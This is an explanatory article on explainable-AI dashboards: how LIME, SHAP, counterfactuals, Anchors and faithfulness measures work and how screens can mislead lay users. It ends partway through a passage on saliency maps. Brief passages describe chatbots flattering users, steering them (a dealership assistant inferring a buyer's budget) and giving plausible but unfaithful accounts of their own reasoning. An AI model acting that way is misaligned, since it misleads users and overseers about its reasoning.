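# Explainable AI dashboards for non-specialists: what they can and cannot reveal about opaque systems

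## What is an explanation dashboard, and who uses it?

An explanation dashboard is a screen that shows people without technical training why an AI system gave a particular output, or what is happening inside the system while it works. A bank can show one to a loan applicant, a hospital to a doctor, and a child-protection agency to the staff who decide which abuse reports to investigate. Many chatbots also display an account of their reasoning next to the answer. Researchers call the field behind these screens explainable AI, or XAI.

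### Models and opacity

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Most AI models today learn to do this from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. A model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan might use income, years in the current job and missed payments as its inputs, or features. The target is whether the borrower repays. Molnar's *Terminology* describes the prediction as the model's guess at the target from the features. A language model has learned from very large amounts of text and can generate, translate or summarise text.

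People rarely use an AI model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An explanation of the model can therefore leave out other parts of the system that affected the result, such as a filter that blocked the answer.

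A system is opaque when nobody can work out how it gets from input to output by inspecting it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons for this: the calculation is too complicated for a human to understand, or its owner keeps it secret. Neural networks, the layered webs of simple calculating units behind today's language models, are opaque because they are too complicated. Even a simple formula is opaque if its owner keeps it secret. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires, and people who looked up the air quality had no way to check the model.

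The two causes often occur together. US courts use a tool called COMPAS in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, and its vendor does not publish the formula. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. If she is right, the task does not require an opaque system.

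Even when a model performs well on tests, people still need to check how it makes decisions. The *Introduction* to Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a problem that its accuracy on the test photographs did not reveal.

### What counts as an explanation

One way to deal with opacity is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation, as with the three rules about age and past crimes. The other is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the fact or the model itself writes when asked. Rudin argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that someone still has to verify the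 claim that a model is inherently interpretable. For example, some language models contain attention weights, numbers that govern how much each word influences the processing of the others, and researchers treated these as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

Explanations also differ in scope. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses the standard terms, in which a local explanation concerns one output and a global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour. A global explanation may not account for a single case. Income may be the most important feature across all of a bank's applicants, but the bank may refuse one applicant because of their address, even though address hardly affects the decision for anyone else.

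An explanation of any scope can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Suppose a phone app used the wolf classifier and captioned a picture "wolf, because of the long muzzle and grey coat", when the classifier had responded to the snow. Most users would accept the caption, since that is how they would recognise a wolf themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a reason attached, and assumes the reason is the model's own. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no cause to doubt it. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model loses some information,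 and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for the decision at hand.

### Three kinds of display

The oldest type of dashboard shows computed reasons for a prediction. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed one, *Sibyl*, with child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county. The screeners work in teams and spend five to ten minutes on each report of possible abuse before deciding whether to investigate. A model with 461 features gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. Sibyl shows a table beneath the score. Each row has a short description of one factor, its value in this case, and a bar. A red bar pointing right means the factor raised the score, and a blue bar pointing left means the factor lowered it. For example, an infant's age might produce a long red bar, and a low number of earlier referrals might produce a blue one. The bar lengths come from SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction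 among its inputs. The table initially shows the ten largest contributions because trial participants complained that there were too many factors.

Other dashboards are tailored to different audiences. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) presents one for lay users that shows a person's predicted diabetes risk beside the population average, lists the factors behind it, and lets the user change age, weight and smoking status to see how the prediction changes. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) saw a score between 0 and 1, its percentile, and automatically generated "reason codes", the short labels that lenders and insurers attach to decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a screen for hospital doctors that plots a patient's risk over time next to a list of critical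 risk factors.

A chatbot gives its explanations as prose, in the same window as its answers. Someone who asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper can then type "why that one?" and get a paragraph of reasons, called a self-explanation. Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace. In a typical product, users can open a panel above the answer to read the trace, though often the company shows only a summary of it. A language model generates the text in the panel, as it does the answer, so the text is not a separate measurement of the computation, although it looks like a log. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours self-explanations that sound right over ones that are faithful.

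A newer, still experimental kind of dashboard displays information drawn from a chatbot's internal computations rather than its words. As a neural network processes a message, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to infer a property from these numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that uses such probes. The chat appears on the right of the screen, and a panel on the left lists the user's presumed age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four start at "unknown" and change as the conversation goes on. The user can also set one by hand and have the chatbot answer again.

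### Who looks at the screen, and for what

Researchers have grouped the audience for explanations in several ways. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists four groups (developers, validators, operators and subjects) and recommends grouping people by goal, because those with different job titles often want the same thing. Developers and auditors have the training to use more technical tools. Three aims cover most of what non-specialists want from a dashboard.

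Refused loan applicants, rejected tenants and patients whose insurers will not pay want to contest the decisions made about them. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, call such people decision subjects and argue that explanations must give them enough information to do so, often including information about their legal rights. A useful display would show which facts about them the system used, so that they could spot errors, and what would have changed the result.

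A doctor, judge or child-welfare screener who uses a system's advice is still responsible for the outcome, and wants to know when to overrule the advice. That depends partly on what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but she suspects that many do not know this. A list of the model's factors would help only a judge who noticed that this one was missing.

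Chatbot users usually aren't facing a formal decision, but they want to know whether the system is steering them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour towards some goal without that person's full awareness, and sycophancy as the tendency of AI systems to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them bad information. In *Inside the Black Box*, Weaver (2025) relays legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealership's AI assistant that chats casually with a buyer and, by the end, may have a good estimate of how much the buyer is ready to spend. Both the buyer and the salesman would like to see that estimate, and Weaver asks whether tools like TalkTuner are for everyday users, companies that profit from them, or regulators.

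A dashboard that serves one of these aims can fail another. Sibyl's table suits the screeners because they already weigh risk factors against protective ones, and the red and blue bars let them compare their list with the model's. A parent under investigation would learn from the same table that earlier referrals had raised the score. The table doesn't show whether those referrals were well founded, which is what the parent would want to dispute.

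Even within one office, a view's usefulness can depend on its purpose. Sibyl had a "sandbox" page where screeners could alter a factor and watch the score change. They thought it could help supervisors review past decisions, but worried that in live cases colleagues would read it as advice on what to change in a family's life, when the model had learned correlations, not causal effects. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch when engineers give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables. The decision-makers want to know whether a feasible intervention would alter the prediction, and whether they can trust the data.

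Better design would fix some of this, but the groups involved also have different interests. Mansi and colleagues point out that whoever deploys a system usually shapes its explanations too, and has little reason to give people subject to the system's decisions information they could use against the deployer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) finds a related conflict, in which regulators and auditors ask for formality and accountability while end users want simplicity.

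### Three tests

A dashboard works if it accurately reflects what the model does, people read it correctly, and they then judge or act better than they would have without it.

Asking users cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

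Users can misread a display even when it represents the model faithfully. Sibyl's score estimates the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, not the likelihood of abuse. Before the factor table existed, one team of screeners who saw only the score said they did not know enough about its meaning to use it accurately. The designers also had to drop the phrase "positive contribution" from the table, because a screener could take it as good news about the family when it meant that a factor had raised the score, as a data scientist would understand.

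Better judgement means appropriate reliance: accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A dashboard can also encourage overreliance, which is accepting the output when it is wrong. When Zytek and colleagues tested Sibyl with 12 data and social scientists who had no experience of child welfare, one wrote of using the score to justify closing a case "without exploring in detail all the factors". These participants reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the professional screeners, but these self-reported figures do not show which group made better decisions.

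Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

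Much of the research has measured users' opinions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, cites an earlier survey in which questionnaires mainly asked people about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Such answers are hard to interpret. In the Sibyl trials, professional screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view of the case, which does not help them decide when to overrule it.

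## How does a dashboard work out the reasons it shows?

The bars, rules and sentences on a dashboard for a predictive model usually come from a second program. This program gives the model altered inputs, records the outputs and summarises how they change, without examining the model's internal workings. Several such programs are in common use, each suited to different questions.

Take a bank whose model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that they will repay a loan. Staff or applicants could ask the following about it:

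| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| LIME | Which factors matter most to the score for applicants very like this one? |
| SHAP | How far did each factor move this applicant's score from the average? |
| Counterfactual search | What is the smallest change that would have got this applicant the loan? |
| Anchors | Which of this applicant's details are enough to produce the same result almost every time? |
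| Permutation importance | How much worse are the model's predictions when one factor is scrambled? |
| Partial dependence plot | How does the average score change as one factor rises or falls? |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier applicants resembled this one, and how did they fare? |

### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", where "model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why a post landed under atheism, LIME works as follows:

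1. It makes thousands of copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count most.
4. It picks a small number of words, K, and fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities. In a linear model each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
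5. It shows those amounts as bars.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the original model and $\pi_x$ measures how close each copy is to the case *x*. The first term is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of *f* and *g*. The second is a penalty for complexity, which in practice only enforces the limit of K words. For a loan applicant, the program varies features such as income and postcode instead of deleting words.

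The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's bars highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. People can see without training in statistics that something is wrong with a classifier that relies on such words.

Step 4 is the weak point, because if the model behaves erratically even among close copies, no linear model will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this and suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and telling the user the result. The random copies also introduce error, so a second run can produce somewhat different bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that people who rely on LIME should not overlook this uncertainty.

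### SHAP: dividing up the gap from the average

SHAP, the source of the red and blue bars in Sibyl, starts from the average score and accounts for the whole distance between it and the applicant's own score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for doing this from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the features are the players. Feature *i* receives

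$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v(S)* is the expected score given only the features in *S*, so the square bracket is the change in that score when *i* is added to *S*. If the features are revealed one at a time, the fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The whole formula is therefore the average change over all orders.

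Two features have only two possible orders. Suppose the average score is 0.50 and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.60 given income alone, 0.30 given postcode alone, and 0.35 given both, so the bank refuses the loan.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
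| Postcode first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.225 |

The two averages sum to −0.15, which is the gap between 0.35 and 0.50. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have this property and two others: a missing feature gets a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before.

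On the applicant's screen, all of this might become: "Your score was below average, mainly because of your postcode. Your income counted in your favour." That is a fair summary of the calculation, but it leaves out:

- the size of the two effects (postcode had three times the effect of income);
- who makes up the "average";
- the bank's cut-off, and so how close the applicant came to it;
- the fact that postcode did more damage once income was taken into account (0.25 against 0.20), and that SHAP splits the difference by convention;
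- why the model penalises this postcode, and whether it stands in for something else, such as ethnicity;
- whether the bank has the right postcode on file;
- what the applicant could do to get a loan.

The applicant also never sees how values are chosen for the features left out of the calculation. Most models cannot run with the postcode left blank, so the result for "income alone" is an average over many possible postcodes. Strictly, these should be the postcodes where people with that income live. A common shortcut treats the features as independent and draws postcodes from the whole dataset, which can pair a very low income with the postcode of the most expensive street in town.

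Exact SHAP values are rarely practical to compute because each extra feature doubles the number of groups. Twenty features already give more than a million groups, and Sibyl's model has 461 features. Programs estimate the values from a sample of groups instead. One popular method, Kernel SHAP, is close to LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that if LIME's regression uses a particular set of weights, its bars become Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, which is one reason the two methods can disagree about the same applicant.

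### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

Neither set of bars shows the applicant how to get a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations that do. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. This reveals nothing about the model's internal logic, but Wachter and colleagues argue that the applicant doesn't need to know that logic to act on the explanation or dispute it.

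To find such a statement, a program searches for an imaginary applicant *c* who resembles the real applicant *x* but gets the desired result *y*:

$$\arg\min_c \; \text{yloss}(f(c), y) + |x - c|$$

The first term is large while the model still gives *c* the wrong result. The second grows as *c* moves away from *x*. To compare pounds with years, the program divides each change by the feature's typical spread in the data. If incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000, and time in the current job by four years, a £10,000 rise counts as much as four more years in the job. This spread measures how much people differ, not how hard the feature is for one person to change.

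A single suggestion may be useless to the person who receives it, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan built DiCE, which returns several at once (*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, 2019). Their version of the formula has a third term that rewards suggestions for differing from each other. The program starts from random values and adjusts them for up to 5,000 steps. Researchers also usually want sparsity, which *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes as changing only a limited number of features. DiCE therefore trims its suggestions afterwards.

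Without constraints, the search can suggest changes that no one could make, such as earning a higher degree while getting younger. Users of DiCE can rule out some of these by fixing a feature or limiting its range, and Mothilal and colleagues add a filter for causal impossibilities. They also point out that an absurd suggestion can be informative. For example, if the search shows that a different race would have secured the loan, an auditor has found a bias in the model.

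Mothilal and colleagues claim that counterfactuals have an advantage over LIME and SHAP. A counterfactual is always true of the model, because the model itself scored the imaginary applicant, whereas LIME's bars describe a simplified substitute. But a counterfactual shows only how the model scored that one imaginary applicant on that day. Other changes might also secure the loan, and an income of £46,000 might not, since an opaque model's score need not rise steadily with income. The advice also assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when the applicant gets a pay rise.

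### Anchors: which details are enough

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe a problem with LIME, their earlier method. For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might then wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in "not good" too, because LIME's bar chart doesn't show which other sentences the weight applies to.

An anchor is an if-then rule about a model's predictions. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will call it positive at least 95% of the time, whatever the other words are. If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply.

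The program starts with an empty rule and tries each detail of the case as the first condition. For each detail, it generates examples that share that detail but differ elsewhere, and checks how often the model's prediction stays the same. This proportion is the rule's precision. The program adds the detail with the highest precision to the rule, then adds further details in the same way until the tests give strong evidence that precision has reached 95%. If several rules meet this threshold, it selects the one with the greatest coverage, meaning it applies to the most cases.

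On data from the loan website Lending Club, a US credit score (FICO score) of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For some people with scores between 649 and 699, the rule also included the loan amount, and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000 led to a prediction of a good loan. An applicant with a score of 600 would learn from the first rule that their income and job almost certainly made no difference to the prediction, but not what score they need, because the rule covers only scores of 649 or less.

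The line itself may be partly an artefact. The Alan Turing Institute notes that Anchors has to cut continuous quantities into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. Rules can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original experiments on income, reoffending and loan data, and in all three found overlapping anchors with opposite predictions. An applicant in the overlap would fit one rule for a good loan and another for a bad one. Both rules can be true because each allows for exceptions, but a dashboard that shows only one will look more certain than it should.

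### The whole model, and past cases

A bank manager or regulator may be more interested in how the model behaves overall than in one refusal. Permutation importance is the simplest way to rank the model's features. Suppose the model correctly predicts the outcome for 80% of past borrowers. The program shuffles the income column, so that each borrower has somebody else's income, and runs the model again. If accuracy falls to 70%, the importance of income is 10 percentage points.

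Like any global explanation, the ranking may not show what decided a single case. If shuffling postcodes lowers the figure only to 79%, postcode will rank near the bottom, even though it was the main reason for refusing the applicant in the SHAP example.

A bank could also train a second model without postcodes and compare the two. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) treats this as a different measurement, because it tests whether postcodes are needed to train an equally good model, not whether the existing model relies on them. The second model might do just as well by using a stand-in, such as the branch where people applied. The bank could then truthfully report that postcodes are unnecessary, even though the model that refused the applicant relied on them.

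Unlike a ranking, a partial dependence plot shows whether increasing an input tends to raise or lower the model's score. For example, the program sets everyone's income to £20,000 and averages the model's scores, then repeats this for £25,000, £30,000 and so on, and draws a line through the results. Because the line shows an average, it can hide differences between groups. If higher income raised the scores of employees and lowered those of the self-employed, the line might be flat, and income would seem not to matter.

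Dashboards can also show real people instead of calculations. Some methods choose prototypes, which are typical cases from the original data, and "criticisms", which are cases the prototypes represent badly. Others find the past case nearest to the one in question. A previous applicant who got the loan has a combination of age, income and education that exists in real life, whereas DiCE's imaginary applicants may not. But the nearest real person may differ from the current applicant in ten ways at once, and the applicant can't tell which of them mattered. Which case is nearest also depends on how the designer measured similarity.

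### Tools that put the methods on a screen

Google's What-If Tool is an early example of a dashboard for trying out changes. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates it on 500 people from US census data, with two models that predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Each person appears as a dot. The user can click a dot to see that person's details, edit a value such as capital gains, and run the models again. The tool can also find the most similar person with a different prediction and highlight how the two differ. Other tabs show the spread of each feature and several measures of fairness.

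The designers originally meant the tool for journalists, activists and civil society groups. But it needs a trained model and a dataset, and after trials they settled for people with some experience of machine learning, such as data scientists and computer science students. A refused applicant has neither the model nor the data. Its main screens need no code, but connecting the tool to a model still takes programming skills, according to *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025).

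Google also doesn't seem to be developing it much. RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects, lists the latest release as October 2021. In May 2025, a similar index, Ecosyste.ms, showed no code updates since September 2024 and 91 reported problems and proposed changes still waiting, though the project was officially open. An organisation that adopted it now would probably have to fix problems itself.

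Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard is also for people who build or check models. It combines tools for finding the groups on which a model makes the most errors, ranking features, comparing groups for fairness and generating counterfactuals with DiCE. It also estimates causal effects, which the methods above do not.

The open-source library explainerdashboard produces a web page of charts from a trained model. In the master's thesis *Maxplain*, Deb (2023) showed its output to online crowd workers in two scenarios, credit risk and the risk of reoffending. For a single case, the workers saw a plot of each feature's contribution. For the model as a whole, they saw features ranked by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring plus and minus signs. Ignoring the signs stops opposite effects from cancelling out, so a feature that raised half the scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by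 0.1 ranks high instead of averaging zero. However, the reader cannot tell from the ranking whom the feature helped or hurt.

DashAI is more accessible to people who don't program. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can upload a dataset, train a model and generate explanations entirely through menus. DashAI offers permutation importance, partial dependence plots and Kernel SHAP.

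*IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) describes a prototype for a mixed audience that combines the explanation methods LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE. Each person first chooses one of five roles (developer, user, business, regulator or affected person), each with its own recommended view. The tabs correspond to questions such as why the system gave this result, why it did not give another, and what would happen if an input changed. People can switch the format between text, rules, tables and charts, and a guide explains which method suits which question.

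Speckmann and colleagues interviewed seven people who had tried it, for one to two hours each. Three were experts with doctorates in information systems, and four were lay users aged 25 to 30 with at most a year's experience of machine learning. Reactions were largely positive, and one lay user with no prior knowledge answered most of the exercise questions alone. One expert thought lay users would need more context, and two wanted more ways for developers to explore the data.

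Seven interviews can reveal confusing labels (an earlier round led the designers to rename several tabs), but they cannot establish that five separate views serve five groups better than one would. The demonstration model classified iris flowers from four petal and sepal measurements, which fit easily on a screen, and nobody had anything at stake. A loan or child-welfare model has many more features, some of them sensitive, and someone has to decide which ones the reader will see.

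### How the screen changes the message

All of these tools shorten or rephrase what the method calculated, and they can give quite different impressions without showing a false number. The loan example shows most of the ways this happens.

Dashboards most often shorten an explanation by showing only the largest factors. In the loan case, a screen with room for one reason would show the applicant's postcode and omit their income. When a model has many features, the omitted ones can together have more effect than those shown. If a model had 461 features, as Sibyl's does, and the dashboard listed ten, the other 451 could contribute just 0.001 each and still add up to 0.451, twice the effect of postcode in the loan case.

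Shortening a list of reasons is a particular problem when the list is a rule, because a rule with fewer conditions covers more cases and the full rule's 95% precision no longer applies. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) describes a system that uses Anchors to explain its guesses about what people are doing at home. When a rule has more than three conditions, the system keeps the first three and turns them into a sentence. One of the original anchors for reoffending had five conditions: male, black, one to five previous offences, unmarried, and a crime not against property. Shortened to the first three, it would be an untested claim about all black men with one to five previous offences.

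Rounding distorts the reasons less. To one decimal place, income's +0.075 becomes +0.1 and postcode's −0.225 becomes −0.2, so postcode seems to have twice the effect of income instead of three times. The bars add up to −0.1, although the applicant was 0.15 below average.

Merging features can hide information that an applicant would want to challenge. A designer might simplify the chart by combining the bars for postcode and income into one labelled "personal circumstances: −0.15". The arithmetic would be correct, but the applicant would not learn that the model had used their postcode, or that their income had helped.

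Changing the comparison group can reverse the explanation. Suppose the dashboard compares the applicant only with others from the same postcode, whose average score is 0.30, so the applicant's 0.35 is now above average. Postcode contributes nothing, because everyone in the group shares it, and income contributes +0.05. The screen could truthfully read "You scored above average for your area, thanks to your income." That message gives no reason for the refusal, although the model and its decision are the same as before.

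A dashboard also needs a way to put its reasons into words. A fixed template is predictable, but it still has to use a word such as "because" for what was only a difference between average scores. Some designers now use a language model instead. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024), a language model takes DiCE's output, for example five versions of a person who would have crossed an income threshold, and explains the set to that person in ordinary language. Prose is easier to take in than a grid of altered values, but which versions are stressed now depends on the language model, which can also introduce mistakes that a reader who sees only the paragraph cannot catch.

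## How far can those reasons depart from what the model does?

A dashboard's reasons can be wrong even before a designer shortens or rewords them, because the method that calculated them may misdescribe the model. Nobody has a list of the true reasons to check them against, so researchers work out what an explanation implies about the model's outputs and test whether the outputs match.

### Measuring faithfulness

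One kind of test removes inputs by replacing them with neutral values. If a dashboard names postcode and income as the main reasons for a refusal, neutralising both should change the score a lot. Researchers call the size of this change the explanation's comprehensiveness. A tester can also keep those two inputs and neutralise everything else. If the two account for the result, the score should barely move. Researchers use the term "sufficiency" for the amount by which the score falls, so a low figure is good, despite the name.

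Another kind of test treats the bars as predictions. If the bar for postcode is −0.2, neutralising the postcode should raise the score by about 0.2. The tester makes many such changes and averages the squared errors, and the result is the explanation's infidelity. In symbols:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

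Here *s(x)* is the model's score for the case, *R* is the set of named inputs, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the case without those inputs, and $x^{R}$ is the case with only those inputs. $\phi$ denotes the bars, and *I* is a change to the inputs.

These measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove with a small example. Their model has four unnamed inputs; call them income, debt, postcode and job. It gives one applicant a score of 20. Neutralising a single input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Three explanations compete:

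| Explanation | Bars (income, debt, postcode, job) | Two inputs named | Score if only those two remain (high is good) | Fall if those two go (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 3, 2, 1 | income, debt | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Y | 2, 4, 3, 1 | debt, postcode | 7 | 15 | 25.5 |
| Z | 2, 1, 4, 3 | postcode, job | 6 | 19 | 28 |

Y does better than Z when the tester keeps the named inputs, but worse when the tester removes them. X perfectly predicts the effect of each single change, yet comes last on both of the other measures. The calculations are all correct. The rankings differ because the inputs work in combination. Income matters a great deal when the other three inputs are present, but income and debt on their own produce almost no score.

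An explanation that lists "postcode, job" could mean that the score depends on those two inputs, or that those two alone would produce it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone decides which claim the explanation is meant to convey. They analyse eight published measures of faithfulness in this way and recommend choosing among them according to the explanation's purpose.

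The main example is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, which lists the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a version of SHAP. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Overdue debts add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the overdue debts and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

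Ranking the factors by what correcting each one would achieve can also miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither factor gets any credit in the ranking.

Removal tests can also mislead by creating unusual cases. An applicant with a director's job and a neutral income may be unlike anybody in the training data, and the score may jump because the combination is strange. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the removed inputs, but then they are testing a different model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they could not retrain it.

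A change in a faithfulness score does not show that a model has become fairer or less fair. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a step meant to weaken stereotypes. Over five training runs, the step consistently worsened the SHAP explanations' sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, but did not change accuracy or the gaps between demographic groups. The step had the same effect when they shuffled the word pairs that defined the stereotypes, so the effect did not depend on the stereotypes.

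### One model, two correct answers

SHAP can give two different answers about the same model even when both are computed exactly. For example, a model might score people only by postcode group, A, which is 0 or 1, with the score equal to A. The two groups are equally common. Ethnicity, B, is also 0 or 1 and always equals A, because everyone in a postcode group has the same ethnicity, but the model never reads B.

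For a person with A = B = 1, the score is 1 and the average is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between ethnicity and postcode. This requires calculating the expected score given only the person's ethnicity. One version of SHAP fills in the missing postcode from the whole population, regardless of ethnicity, and gets 0.5. The other fills it in from people of the same ethnicity, who all live in postcode group 1, and gets 1.

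| How SHAP fills in missing values | Knowing nothing | Only A | Only B | Both | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From everybody | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From people who match on the known input | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the top row, learning B never changes the expected score, so B gets no credit. In the bottom row, whichever input comes first accounts for the whole 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25.

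The two calculations give different answers about whether the model used ethnicity. Under the first, it did not, because the program would produce the same score if B alone changed. Under the second, ethnicity counted as much as postcode, because knowing a person's ethnicity is enough to predict their score exactly. Each answer is correct under its own convention, but a dashboard usually shows only one and doesn't name the convention.

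Each version can also mislead an auditor. If the bank replaced this model with one that read ethnicity directly and ignored postcode, the matching version would still show 0.25 for both features, so an auditor relying on it could not tell the two models apart. The other version would show the difference, but its zero for ethnicity in the original model could reassure an auditor even though that model gives every member of one ethnic group a 1 and every member of the other a 0.

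*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that the matching version can give large contributions to completely irrelevant inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make methods that score inputs one at a time fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. A combined bar for postcode and ethnicity would read 0.5 under both conventions, but it would not show which of the two the model used, which an applicant alleging discrimination might well need to know.

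### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered. A doctor might see a scan with a bright patch over the suspected tumour. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether such maps would change if the model had learned nothing. They used two tests:

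1. Replace the network's learned numbers with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and draw the map again each time.
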